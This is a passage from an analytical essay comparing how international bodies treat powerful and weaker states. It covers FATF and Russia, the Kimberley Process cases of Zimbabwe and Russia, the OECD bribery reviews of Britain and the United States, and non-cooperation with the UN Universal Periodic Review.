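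These findings are hard to reconcile with Russia's FATF ratings. In 2019 FATF rated Russia compliant on Recommendation 29, which covers financial intelligence units, and largely compliant on company ownership. Russia may have got worse since then, as the Commission says it has on ownership. The Commission and FATF may also have applied the same standard differently. They agree most closely on crypto-assets, where the Eurasian Group's experts had already lowered Russia's rating.

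The Commission's review was also much thinner than a mutual evaluation, and the Commission describes it as a preliminary analysis of immediately available information. According to RTVI's *Россию внесли в «черный список» ЕС по отмыванию денег*, a Rosfinmonitoring representative called the decision politicised and complained that the EU had prepared it without Russia's participation, contrary to the EU's own procedure. He also said the Commission had identified no specific deficiencies. That is unfair, since the regulation describes three, although it cites no particular Russian law.

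Politics clearly influenced the decision. RBC-Ukraine reported that the Commission had promised to complete the review by the end of 2025 to win lawmakers' support for taking the United Arab Emirates and Gibraltar off the EU list. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, welcomed Russia's listing, saying that any means of pushing Russia into real negotiations was good. This doesn't disprove the three deficiencies, but it weakens any claim that the EU listed Russia purely because of its financial controls.

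The Commission succeeded where Ukraine had failed largely because a single government friendly to Russia could not block its decision. Under the EU's procedure, the decision stands unless Parliament or a qualified majority of member states rejects it. The EU also had less trade to lose than Russia's larger trading partners. OSW calculates that EU trade with Russia had fallen to about €13 billion in the third quarter of 2025, around 1 per cent of the EU's external trade.

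When the EU acts alone, its rules bind only businesses under EU law. OSW still expects some effect beyond Europe, because banks in China, India and the Emirates may cut back their Russian business to protect their relationships with European banks. That pressure comes from the size of the EU market, so a smaller group of countries could not count on it.

The EU's listing was not equally strict with all countries either. The Commission created a new category for countries that FATF has suspended but not listed, and placed only Russia in it. The United States has a low FATF rating on company ownership, one of the areas where the Commission faulted Russia, but the duty to complete a review covered only suspended countries.

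### Protection or restraint?

FATF may have spared Russia from being listed, the penalty that would have hurt it, because Russia is a great power. Or it may have punished Russia for the war but kept its lists for countries with weak financial controls.

The ratings support the second reading. Under the numerical test, a small country with Russia's 2019 results would not have gone to the review group either, so favouritism isn't needed to explain why Russia did not. FATF's members would also have had good reason not to black-list a country for waging war, because banks would have less reason to use the lists to judge financial risk if they came to see them as a record of diplomatic quarrels.

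But the case for restraint depends on ratings from 2019, and much of what Ukraine complains about happened later. FATF warned in 2024 of proliferation financing and closer financial ties with countries under countermeasures, both of which its standards cover. Russia's limits on cooperation with "unfriendly" states also resemble one of the recognised grounds for nomination, a consistent failure to help foreign investigators, though Russia could reply that other governments had cut it off first. Members could have settled such questions by examining the evidence, and one of Reuters' sources said they wanted more of it, but two years later they had announced no result.

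Diplomacy has influenced FATF's lists in other cases, as its treatment of Iran in 2016 showed. Pakistan's listing in 2018 probably followed a nomination, whereas at least one nomination of Russia, or 14 by Polyakova's count, did not lead to a listing. Pakistan's financial controls may well have been worse, but the comparison suggests that a nomination succeeds more easily when no large economy is willing to object.

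The suspension also raises a question of equal treatment, because the United States and Britain kept their FATF membership after invading Iraq in 2003. To justify the difference, FATF could cite the scale of the war in Ukraine and the UN General Assembly's demand that Russia withdraw. But it had no published test for suspending a member over an invasion, so outsiders cannot check whether it would treat another state the same way.

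FATF decides by consensus, so China, India and the other reported objectors probably let the suspension pass in 2023. If so, they accepted a penalty that took away Russia's status but refused one that would also have burdened their own banks. This fits the first reading better than the second, although Russia was protected by its trading partners rather than by any power it still had inside FATF.

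Russia's next evaluation will be a better test of the ratings. Polyakova expects it in 2028, nine years after the last one. If enough of Russia's effectiveness ratings drop to reach the referral threshold, the review group will have to consider its case without a nomination from Ukraine, though Russia's trading partners could still block a listing.

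## Zimbabwe and Russia in the Kimberley Process

Unlike FATF, the Kimberley Process has no ratings or thresholds. Its members decide almost everything by consensus, which makes it a useful case for seeing how much allies can protect a state. In 2009 they declined to suspend Zimbabwe, although their own reviewers had recommended suspension after the army killed diamond miners. Since 2022 they have not managed to put Russia's diamonds on the agenda.

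### How the scheme decides

Governments launched the Kimberley Process in 2003, after rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia had largely financed civil wars by selling diamonds. According to IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026), it has 60 participants representing 86 countries. The numbers differ because the EU and its member states take part as a single bloc. Diamond companies and campaign groups attend as observers, who can argue about a decision but cannot block it.

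Under the founding text, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), a government certificate should accompany every shipment of rough diamonds, and participants should not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. A state that loses its place in the scheme therefore loses nearly all of its legal export market. The certificate certifies that the stones are not conflict diamonds, which the Kimberley Process's *Find answers to the big challenges we face* defines as rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance armed conflicts "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The definition does not cover diamonds that a government sells to fund war or the repression of its own people.

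Participants in the Kimberley Process reach decisions by consensus. If that proves impossible, the chair conducts consultations, but no vote follows. Nothing in the scheme's text stops the accused state from objecting, and no article deals with suspension or expulsion. Changing the text also takes consensus.

Agreement among so many governments is easily blocked, especially since one of the 60 participants is the accused state, which has a strong reason to object. Even if each participant had only a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a suspension, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent.

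Peer review is also weaker than in FATF. Members can send a review mission when there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only if the state concerned consents to the visit and to the mission's size, membership and terms. Under the text, everyone should keep discussions of compliance strictly confidential. The chair leads the search for a compromise. The post normally passes to another government each year, and it had no permanent secretariat to support it until 2024.

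### The review of Marange

Marange is a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe. In October 2008 the army attacked the unlicensed miners there to take control of the field. Partnership Africa Canada's *Suspending Zimbabwe from the Kimberley Process is Essential* (2009) says soldiers murdered scores of miners, while Global Witness's *Return of the Blood Diamond* puts the number killed in the hundreds.

Zimbabwe accepted a review mission, which visited from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Kpandel Fiya, Liberia's deputy minister of mines, led the team, which had ten members according to Human Rights Watch (2009). He said the team had seen "direct involvement of the military in illegal mining", IDEX Online reported. The mission also documented extensive smuggling, and violence by police and soldiers against local people. In its interim report, the mission recommended that members begin suspending Zimbabwe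 from importing and exporting rough diamonds for at least six months, or until another team found that the country met the minimum standards.

The reviewers were strict with Zimbabwe, even though an official from another poor African state led them. They may have first softened in their final report. Golan (2009), in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*, described it as calling on Zimbabwe to suspend itself, which would leave the first step to Zimbabwe. The findings were still damning. The reviewers suspected that smugglers had taken 59 per cent of the country's 2008 diamond production abroad.

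The plenary met in Swakopmund, Namibia, that November but could not agree on suspension, according to Annie Dunnebacke of the campaign group Global Witness, cited in Bizcommunity's *Zim* (2009). Members adopted a Joint Work Plan instead. The Kimberley Process decision describes the plan as the joint work of Zimbabwe and the scheme, and promises technical help from other members. Human Rights Watch says Zimbabwe proposed it. The plan provided for a phased withdrawal of soldiers from Marange but set no dates. It did not address human rights abuses, according to a news report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zimbabwe* (2009).

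But the work plan still restricted Zimbabwe's exports by requiring a monitor, acceptable to both Zimbabwe and the scheme, to examine and certify every shipment from Marange. Although a single objection had been enough to prevent suspension at Swakopmund, under the plan members who doubted Zimbabwe's compliance could hold up exports from Marange. Zimbabwe kept its membership, but its most important diamond field was under a partial ban for most of the next two years.

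The governments that wanted Zimbabwe suspended may have settled for a plan because they could not have got suspension through the plenary, and the plan gave them some control over the diamonds that mattered most. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* urged them to use that control, warning that the Kimberley Process would lose its legitimacy if it neither suspended Zimbabwe nor kept the ban in place.

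### Who protected Zimbabwe

There is no public record of who spoke for Zimbabwe at Swakopmund, because of the confidentiality rule and the lack of a vote. Governments' public actions over the next two years are a better guide, and most of Zimbabwe's support came from southern Africa.

Namibia chaired the scheme in 2009, Israel in 2010 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2011. Both African chairs had close ties to Zimbabwe. In 1998 Zimbabwe, Namibia and Angola sent troops to defend the Congolese government against rebels. All four countries produce diamonds, so each also had reason to dislike a precedent for punishing a government over how its forces behave around a mine.

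The monitor was Abbey Chikane, a South African who had been the scheme's first chair. Early in 2010 people expected his report to open the way to legal sales. Global Policy Forum carried a protest from Andrew Cranswick, whose company, ACR, was in dispute with the government over Marange. Cranswick called the report a "direct contempt" of Zimbabwe's Supreme Court. Chikane concluded that exports could resume. Members failed to agree on whether to allow them in June 2010, and in July they allowed two supervised sales as a compromise.

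Zimbabwe got its most forceful help from the Congolese chair, Mathieu Yamba, who announced in March 2011 that Marange exports could go ahead. The United States, the EU and Canada replied that members had never agreed to this, while South Africa and other governments in the region took Zimbabwe's side. When members decide by consensus without a vote, a chair can declare that a consensus exists, and objectors then have to persuade the other members that it does not.

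The ban was harder to sustain because traders in India and Dubai would buy stones that American and European companies avoided, and because India's polishing industry wanted a large new supply of cheap rough diamonds. Zimbabwean ministers also threatened to sell without the scheme's approval. If they had done so and found buyers, the critics would have lost both the ban and the monitor. In November 2011, members meeting in Kinshasa agreed to let mines at Marange export. Global Witness left the scheme that year, partly over this case, according to Skyjems, a jeweller's reference site.

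Zimbabwe's defenders argued mainly that sovereignty left each government to police its own mines, and that the killings did not make Marange stones conflict diamonds because soldiers are not rebels. A Kimberley Process question-and-answer paper on changing the definition of conflict diamonds sets out a common version of the second argument, that the scheme is not a human rights organisation and should leave such matters to bodies that are.

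The second argument is sound as a reading of the definition, but it does not excuse the smuggling. Participants agree to run internal controls that keep conflict diamonds out of their exports, and a government that may have lost more than half its output to smugglers is plainly not doing so. That failure alone could have justified the mission's recommendation, whether or not human rights fell within the scheme. Allies therefore did change the result for Zimbabwe, because its peers found a breach of the existing rules and still did not impose the consequence their reviewers had recommended.

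### States the scheme did remove

Other weak states fared worse. In 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because it could not prove the origin of its diamonds, according to doc.surf, an online encyclopedia. Members suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after a rebel coalition seized the capital. They later eased the suspension to a partial embargo and fully readmitted the country in November 2024, according to a Kimberley Process announcement.

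| | Republic of the Congo, 2004 | Central African Republic, 2013 | Zimbabwe, 2009 | Russia, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Could not prove where its diamonds came from | Rebels had taken power | Army violence and smuggling | Diamond income helping to pay for an invasion |
| Covered by existing rules? | Yes | Yes | Smuggling yes, killings disputed | No |
| Functioning government? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
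| Share of world output | Small | Small | Small but rising | About 30 per cent |
| Prominent defenders | None | None | Southern African governments | Belarus, Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan, Mali |
| Result | Removed | Suspended | Work plan, and restrictions on one field until 2011 | No formal discussion |

In all four cases, whether a state escaped punishment fits whether it had allies. The size of its diamond exports does not explain the pattern, because Zimbabwe was still a minor producer in 2009, and neither does having a functioning government, since the Republic of the Congo had one. The Republic of the Congo's most important neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had a reason to want it out, because many of the unexplained stones had probably come from there across the river, and it was losing the revenue.

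The kind of breach explains these outcomes nearly as well as a country's allies do. A certificate states where diamonds come from, so a country that cannot prove origin has failed at the one thing the scheme exists to check. The founders designed the scheme with rebel control of a diamond-producing country in mind. A defender could not say that either case lay outside the rules. Zimbabwe helps to separate the two explanations, because its smuggling was also a plain breach and members did not suspend it. Still, four cases are too few to say how much allies matter in general.

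These two removals are also surprising, because the Kimberley Process text gives an accused state the same right to object as any other member. They were probably possible because consensus depends on how other members treat an objection. A chair can disregard a protest made only by the accused state, particularly when rebels have just overthrown its government, but this is much harder when other members repeat the protest.

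### Russia's diamonds after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia is the world's largest producer of rough diamonds by volume. Its main mining company, the partly state-owned Alrosa, produced about 30 per cent of the world's output in 2021. After the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked the Kimberley Process to discuss whether Russian diamonds were funding the war, and whether the definition of conflict diamonds should cover governments. A draft agenda for the June meeting in Botswana gave the subject one hour, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022). Russia, Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali objected, and the item was dropped from the agenda.

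Russia's delegate wrote that events in Ukraine were "absolutely beyond the scope" of the scheme, and the other four, which had their own interests at stake, made similar points. Russian military contractors had been fighting for Mali's government since the start of the year. The Central African Republic was then the only country under a partial Kimberley embargo, and Russia was working to get it lifted. The Central African Republic thus helped to keep its patron's diamonds off the agenda, and two years later it was fully readmitted. That sequence does not prove a bargain, and the foreign ministry of Britain, one of Russia's strongest critics, also welcomed the readmission (FCDO, 2024).

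Russia's supporters had a better case under the rules than Zimbabwe's. Nobody claimed that Russia had lost control of its mines or falsified certificates. Even Edward Asscher, then president of the World Diamond Council, the industry's representative body, told the November 2022 plenary that a war between two sovereign states "clearly falls outside the current mandate", according to Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Rejects Efforts to Put Russia on Agenda*. An even-handed reviewer applying the existing definition of conflict diamonds would have had to clear Russia.

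The critics responded by trying to change the rules. In June 2022 Ukraine proposed two amendments, one extending the definition of conflict diamonds to cover governments and the other letting members expel, by majority vote, a country that infringes another member's sovereignty. Both amendments needed consensus, so neither could pass without Russia's agreement.

Under the scheme's text, any participant may propose an amendment in writing 90 days before a plenary, and the chair is to place it on the agenda. Ukraine's letter reached the chair about 140 days before the November plenary. But according to the meeting's communiqué, members disagreed about whether letters on the war were relevant to the scheme's mandate, so the issue "was not brought forth for discussion". If Ukraine's letter counted as a formal proposal, a few objections overrode a procedure that did not require consensus.

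That plenary nearly ended without a communiqué because the critics wanted the official record to show that others had refused a debate. A World Diamond Council proposal resolved the dispute (Engineering News, *World Diamond Council proposal breaks Kimberley Process ratification impasse*). The communiqué acknowledged the disagreement and included the governments' letters (European Commission, *The Plenary of the Kimberly Process adopts a final Communiqué in Botswana*, 2022).

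Delegates failed to reach a compromise the following year, when Zimbabwe held the chair and hosted the plenary at Victoria Falls. They had provisionally agreed a communiqué by midnight. The EU then asked for a line noting that Ukraine had requested a discussion of the war, and delegates argued until the meeting broke up at 4 a.m. without a communiqué. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Has a Failure to Communiqué*, they fought mainly over what to call the invasion. Russia insisted on "special military operation" and Ukraine on "war", while others suggested "hostilities". The EU says in its statement on the meeting, *Kimberley Process*, that Russia rejected any reference to the request. The chair, Zimbabwe's Winston Chitando, later issued a non-public statement that left out the disputed paragraph.

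By then, Russia's side had grown beyond the five states of June 2022. According to JCK, most other participants opposed Ukraine, the United States, the EU, Canada and Australia, including non-aligned countries that thought the subject a distraction. The African Diamond Producers Association complained of an "aggressive minority" trying to politicise the meeting, according to Rapaport's *African Producers’ Group Criticizes Efforts to Discuss Russia at KP*. Loyalty to Moscow explains only part of this opposition, because governments that had heard Zimbabwe's sovereignty argument a decade earlier could see that a rule about state violence might one day apply to their own armies.

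In 2023 Western governments also used the consensus rule against Russia, blocking its ally Belarus from becoming vice-chair, the usual step to the chair. They could not take away anything Russia already had, because that too would have required consensus. FATF's members, by contrast, had agreed widely enough to suspend Russia that February.

### Import bans outside the scheme

The G7 group of wealthy democracies could not act through the scheme, so it banned Russian diamonds on its own. The bans began in January 2024 with stones imported directly from Russia and extended from March to Russian stones polished elsewhere. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, presents the EU ban in *Kimberley Process* (2024) as a response to Russia's continued refusal to let the scheme address the war.

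A Kimberley certificate does little to help enforce such a ban. The scheme covers only rough diamonds, so its certificates no longer apply once a stone is cut. India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, according to ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026). Once Russian and African stones have passed through the same workshop, they are hard to tell apart. The EU therefore planned its own system for tracing each diamond to its source.

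Countries that have done nothing wrong bear part of the burden. African producers have to show that their stones are not Russian, and some of their governments complained to JCK's sources that the G7 had hardly consulted them. The Kimberley Process question-and-answer paper had warned that if the scheme failed to decide which sources were acceptable, the market would decide, in ways that "may not affect all countries equally".

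The bans also strained relations within the scheme. Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, who chaired it in 2024 and 2025, criticised the bans at the 2024 plenary, and the EU accused him of making unfounded allegations and abandoning the neutrality his post required. The plenary failed to address Russia's war for the third year running.

### From Dubai to New Delhi

In 2025 the two sides switched roles. African governments had agreed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. At the November plenary in Dubai, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the change because it still left out state forces. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that Bin Sulayem said 30 countries, including every African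 one present, had endorsed the change and a "very small minority" had blocked it.

Supporters could fairly say that the proposal would have been a real advance, because mercenaries and private companies do much of the fighting around mines today and the existing definition covers them only if they are allied with rebels. Opponents feared that a reform that left out state forces would end discussion for years while Russian diamonds continued to be traded with conflict-free certificates. Hans Merket, a researcher in the scheme's civil society coalition, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted such a definition and that the effort was "a lost cause" from the start.

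In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU complained that the scheme had again been unable to discuss Russia's diamonds, about a third of world production. Members also could not agree at first on a chair for 2026. Israel had already blocked Qatar, and South Africa objected to a third year under the Emirates. India eventually took the post. The civil society coalition declined to blame one faction, noting that every proposal had met opposition, and called for the scheme to rethink how it makes decisions.

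The next plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026 and was due to last five days. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, urged delegates to settle the definition that week rather than wait for another cycle of reform. According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, published the next day, the question was still open. India's commerce secretary had set the more modest aim of a communiqué that everyone could sign.

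### What Zimbabwe and Russia have in common

Both states benefited from a rule that leaves trade unchanged unless every government agrees to change it. A few governments could therefore protect them by holding out, almost regardless of the size of the majority on the other side. Zimbabwe's neighbours gave it much the same protection from suspension as Russia had with nearly a third of the world's diamonds. In 2025, the rule served Western governments equally well when they were the ones holding out.

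Members were nevertheless stricter with Zimbabwe. It had to receive inspectors, answer a critical report and submit its Marange stones to a monitor, whereas Russia did not have to answer questions in a formal session. This was partly because Zimbabwe had broken existing rules and Russia had not. But Russia could also help block rule changes that would have covered its conduct. Under the definition of equal strictness used for FATF, Zimbabwe escaped at the consequences stage, whereas Russia escaped earlier because the standard itself did not cover what it was doing.

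A strong state may also need its allies less. The Republic of the Congo was removed even though it presumably wanted to stay. A chair seems unlikely to override an objection from Russia, the largest producer, in the same way, even if no other government joined it. This has never been tested, because at least one other member has always objected alongside Russia.

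## Reviews of the United Kingdom and the United States on bribery and human rights

Peer reviews of foreign bribery and of human rights end in published criticism and recommendations. Unlike the Kimberley Process, they carry no threat of a trade ban that allies could block, so they show more clearly whether governments will criticize a powerful state frankly.

### Britain and the BAE inquiry

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires member countries to make bribing foreign officials a crime. They review one another's laws and prosecutions through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. A country under review can dispute the group's report but cannot veto it.

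The group reviewed Britain in March 2005 and expected a written follow-up two years later. Before then, Britain dropped its best-known foreign bribery case, a Serious Fraud Office investigation into whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems paid bribes to win Saudi contracts known as Al Yamamah. The government and the prosecutors announced on 14 December 2006 that they were ending the inquiry, according to *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008) by CAAT, a group that campaigns against the arms trade. CAAT challenged the decision in court. The High Court ruled it unlawful in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling in July.

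Under Article 5 of the convention, neither national economic interest nor the possible effect on relations with another state may influence a bribery investigation. The British government replied that it had acted for national security, because Saudi Arabia might stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. Article 5 does not mention security, but security is hard to separate from relations with another state when the risk comes from a quarrel with the government whose officials are under suspicion.

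Other members were not persuaded, and at its March 2007 meeting the group reaffirmed its "serious concerns" about the end of the inquiry and ordered a further examination of Britain (OECD 2007). It also credited Britain with extensive work to make companies aware of the law. Three months later, according to Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007), the British government publicly admitted that it had withheld key information from the group. Peer reviewers cannot search a ministry's files, so a government can weaken a review by withholding documents without breaking off cooperation.

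The group carried out its special review in April 2008 and adopted the report, the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), on 16 October. It was "disappointed and seriously concerned" that Britain had still not fixed its bribery laws, according to Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008). Britain had ratified the convention ten years earlier and had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery. The group called the British review its "highest-profile examination yet" in its annual report for 2008.

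The group could not reopen the BAE case, fine Britain or suspend it. It came closest to a penalty when it warned that business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully if Parliament did not act. Still, Britain's peers used severe language for a report on a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The group had also ordered extra reviews of Japan and Luxembourg, so it used the same procedure on large and small economies.

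### Did the review produce the Bribery Act?

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, 18 months after the report. The Act's content suggests that the criticism mattered. The group had complained that British law made it very difficult to convict a company, and the Act created a new offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery by people working for them.

The history before 2008 is a reason not to give the group too much credit. Transparency International complained in *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) that Britain had promised a foreign bribery law in June 2000 and eight years later was still promising one for "next year". The OECD had urged reform for several of those years without getting it. The Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, published a draft bill in November 2008, only a month after the group's report,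 so it must have done most of the drafting before the report came out.

The BAE decision may have made the difference. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption and wanted the inquiry reopened, says that years of inaction provoked the special review but that partner states were "particularly incensed" by the BAE decision. The scandal gave other governments a reason to press harder and left British ministers with a reputation to repair. Most plausibly, the group's pressure brought the law forward by making another postponement embarrassing. That pressure was not enough on its own, because it had not produced the law before 2008.

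The pressure also changed the law, but the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi inquiry. American prosecutors had started their own investigation of BAE, and in 2010 the company pleaded guilty in a US court to a conspiracy that involved false statements about its anti-bribery controls. It paid a fine of $400 million. The group had a new statute to examine in its next full review of Britain, which the OECD (2012) published in March 2012.

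### The American pause in 2025

The United States, which prosecuted BAE, had done the most to enforce rules against foreign bribery. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the 1977 law that American prosecutors use against companies that bribe foreign officials. The order's title gave its purpose as furthering American economic and national security. Article 5 rules out considerations of economic interest, so the order raised the same issue as the BAE decision, but for a whole class of cases.

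Supporters of the pause said that the United States had enforced the law too much and put its own companies at a disadvantage. Nicola Bonucci, a former OECD legal director who oversaw the drafting of the convention, disagreed. In the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, he called the pause "certainly not a welcome signal" and said earlier enforcement was good and important. He and former chairs of the Working Group told the US attorney general in a letter that weaker enforcement would probably expose American companies to more demands for bribes.

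Transparency International (2025) wrote to the Working Group on 19 February, asking it to address the pause at its meeting of 5 to 8 March. The group discussed it, and the OECD (2025) recorded in the public summary that members "heard" the United States give an oral update on the order.

The same summary uses blunter language about Denmark, which had submitted two follow-up reports late. Members "noted with regret" the delay and expressed concern about Denmark's limited engagement. Denmark apologised, and the members agreed to invite its ambassador to the June meeting. Hungary presented a revised action plan that the members monitoring it liked, but the group still agreed to check on Hungary again in June and send a letter from the chair.

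The group may have had reasons other than deference for its milder tone toward the United States, even though a halt to new bribery investigations is more serious than a late report. Denmark had missed fixed deadlines, whereas the American order was less than a month old and nobody yet knew how prosecutors would apply it. The BAE case is another reason to wait before judging the group. It ordered an extra examination of Britain three months after the inquiry ended, but its sharpest criticism came only after 22 months.

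The Justice Department lifted the brief pause on 10 June 2025 and issued new guidelines, according to the National Law Review (2025), whose article argues that the department now favours foreign targets over American ones. In February, the attorney general had already told the FCPA unit to concentrate on bribery that helps drug cartels and other international criminal groups, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Prosecutors unsealed their first new indictment on 11 August, against two Mexican nationals, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025). One case cannot confirm that the department favours foreign targets, but if it does choose defendants by nationality, that conflicts with another part of Article 5, under which the identity of the people or companies involved must not influence an investigation.

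On 20 March 2025 British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a joint anti-corruption taskforce outside the review, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2025* (2025). Britain, which its peers had condemned in 2008 for dropping a case, was helping to lead it. The prosecutors may have planned the taskforce before the American order, but such cooperation matters more if the United States brings fewer cases.

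### Who criticises whom in the Universal Periodic Review

The UN Human Rights Council, a Geneva-based body of 47 elected member states, runs the Universal Periodic Review. In it, governments examine the human rights record of each of the 193 UN members every four to five years. A review usually takes three and a half hours. The state under review may speak for 70 minutes and the other governments share 140, so if 100 take part, each has 84 seconds. Each government makes recommendations in its own name, and the reviewed state then announces which ones it accepts.

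That format records what each government said, which the statistical studies of FATF's ratings could not show. Anyone can compare what France and Cuba said to Egypt on the same day about the same human rights record. If one comment is harsher than the other, Egypt's record cannot explain the difference.

Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, used these data to test whether governments are more lenient towards their partners. They analysed more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two cycles of reviews and measured four kinds of tie between the reviewing and the reviewed state: similar foreign policies, a formal military alliance, arms sales and humanitarian aid. They found strong evidence that governments give their strategic partners less severe comments on average.

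They also found that states accepted recommendations from strategic partners more often than nearly identical ones from governments with weaker ties. In a later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman argues that adversaries condemn abuses readily but often provoke a backlash, while allies have the most influence but are reluctant to use it.

States can also be lenient in which subjects they raise, and an average can hide this. Using data from the same review, Terman and Byun found in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) that states criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten a government's hold on power, and choose safer topics for friends. An ally might recommend better services for disabled people where a rival would raise torture by the police. A simple count would treat these two recommendations alike.

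Shared values may explain part of this pattern. Governments with similar values tend to become allies, and they may sincerely see fewer faults in each other's records. For example, a government that uses the death penalty is unlikely to criticise an ally for using it. Shared values explain less well why the same government would raise a subject with a rival but not with an ally.

Neither finding establishes that governments defer to power. Terman and Voeten tested four kinds of ties between pairs of states, none of which measures how powerful the reviewed state is. But alliances can give strong states an advantage even if no reviewer considers their strength. In an invented example, comments from partners have an average severity of 2, those from neutral governments 3 and those from rivals 4. A great power with 50 partners, 30 neutral reviewers and 20 rivals receives an average of 2.7, while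 a small state with 10 partners, 85 neutral reviewers and 5 rivals receives 2.95. If the great power had as many rivals as partners, its average would be 3 and its advantage would disappear.

One anonymous remark from November 2025 suggests that fear of a strong state also plays a part. When the United States did not attend its review, some diplomats were relieved that they would not have to comment on President Trump's record. One Western diplomat called the absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", according to the news report *US snubs UN meeting on its human rights record* (2025). The remark points to worry about the consequences of speaking rather than agreement with American policy.

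### Israel's absence in 2013

Israel missed its review before the United States did. It had cut ties with the Council in March 2012 over an inquiry into settlements in the West Bank, and it did not appear for its review on 29 January 2013. In the draft decision *The non-cooperation of a State under Review with the Universal Periodic Review* (UN Human Rights Council, 2013), the Council's president proposed moving the review to October or November at the latest. He would urge Israel to return in the meantime, and the Council would consider "any steps that may be deemed appropriate" by its June session. The draft also made this approach a precedent for all similar cases. UN News' *In face of non-cooperation, UN calls on Israel to take part* reported that the Council took its decision by consensus.

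Several governments thought this too lenient. *UN avoids Israel showdown, delays rights review*, by Lazaroff, reports that Pakistan's ambassador, speaking for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, doubted that the Council would be so understanding with a country less close to the major powers. The American ambassador, Eileen Donahoe, praised the compromise and valued the review because it applied to all UN members "on equal terms".

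The patient approach worked. The Council's president wrote to Israel again in May and received a written reply on 3 June, according to his report to the UN Human Rights Council (2013). The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* records that an Israeli delegation attended on 29 October 2013, nine months late.

### The United States stays away

The United States left the Council during President Trump's first term but still took part in its own review in 2020. It stopped commenting on other countries' records on the day of his second inauguration in January 2025 and submitted no report on its own, according to C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*. It sent no delegation to Geneva for the review on 7 November 2025. The State Department said it would not accept lectures on human rights from Council members such as Venezuela, China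 or Sudan.

The Council adopted a decision the same day without a vote. It called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to encourage this, and moved the review to 2026. Governments responded differently, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025). Cuba called American behaviour irresponsible and said Washington was afraid of the result. China called the text "not strong enough" because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report. The EU, whose members include many American allies, regretted "any situation in which full engagement with the mechanism does not occur", including this one.

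These speeches follow the pattern Terman and Voeten found, in which rivals are harsh and allies are mild. Yet the rivals did not act on their criticism. Any Council member could have asked for a vote, but China and Cuba joined the consensus. Cuba said it joined on the understanding that the decision followed the 2013 precedent and was mainly procedural. Governments that expect criticism of their own records have reason to keep the penalty for non-cooperation light.

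Despite a year of encouragement, the United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026, and its State Department said "we give no credibility to the agency", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). The Council again agreed to a delay without a vote, this time citing "continued non-cooperation". The new dates are 18 to 29 January 2027, according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed*, which also quotes an EU statement almost identical to the previous year's.

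Nicaragua's case helps test whether the Council gave the United States special treatment. Nicaragua is a poor Central American state with little influence, and it stopped cooperating with its own review in 2025. ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026) reports that Nicaragua had already presented its report and heard recommendations, but did not attend the session that was to adopt the outcome.

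| | Israel | Nicaragua | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The review, January 2013 | Adoption of the outcome, after attending the review | The review, November 2025 and November 2026 |
| Council's response | One postponement | Three postponements | Two postponements |
| Result | Attended in October 2013 | New date at the Council's 65th session | New date in January 2027 |

The Council was equally strict in the narrow sense, because it responded to non-cooperation by a great power, an American ally and a weak state with the same appeal to return and a new date. Nicaragua's three postponements also weaken Pakistan's suspicion that only friends of the major powers would get such patience. The comparison is not exact, because other governments had already put their criticisms of Nicaragua on record, while the United States has so far avoided hearing any.

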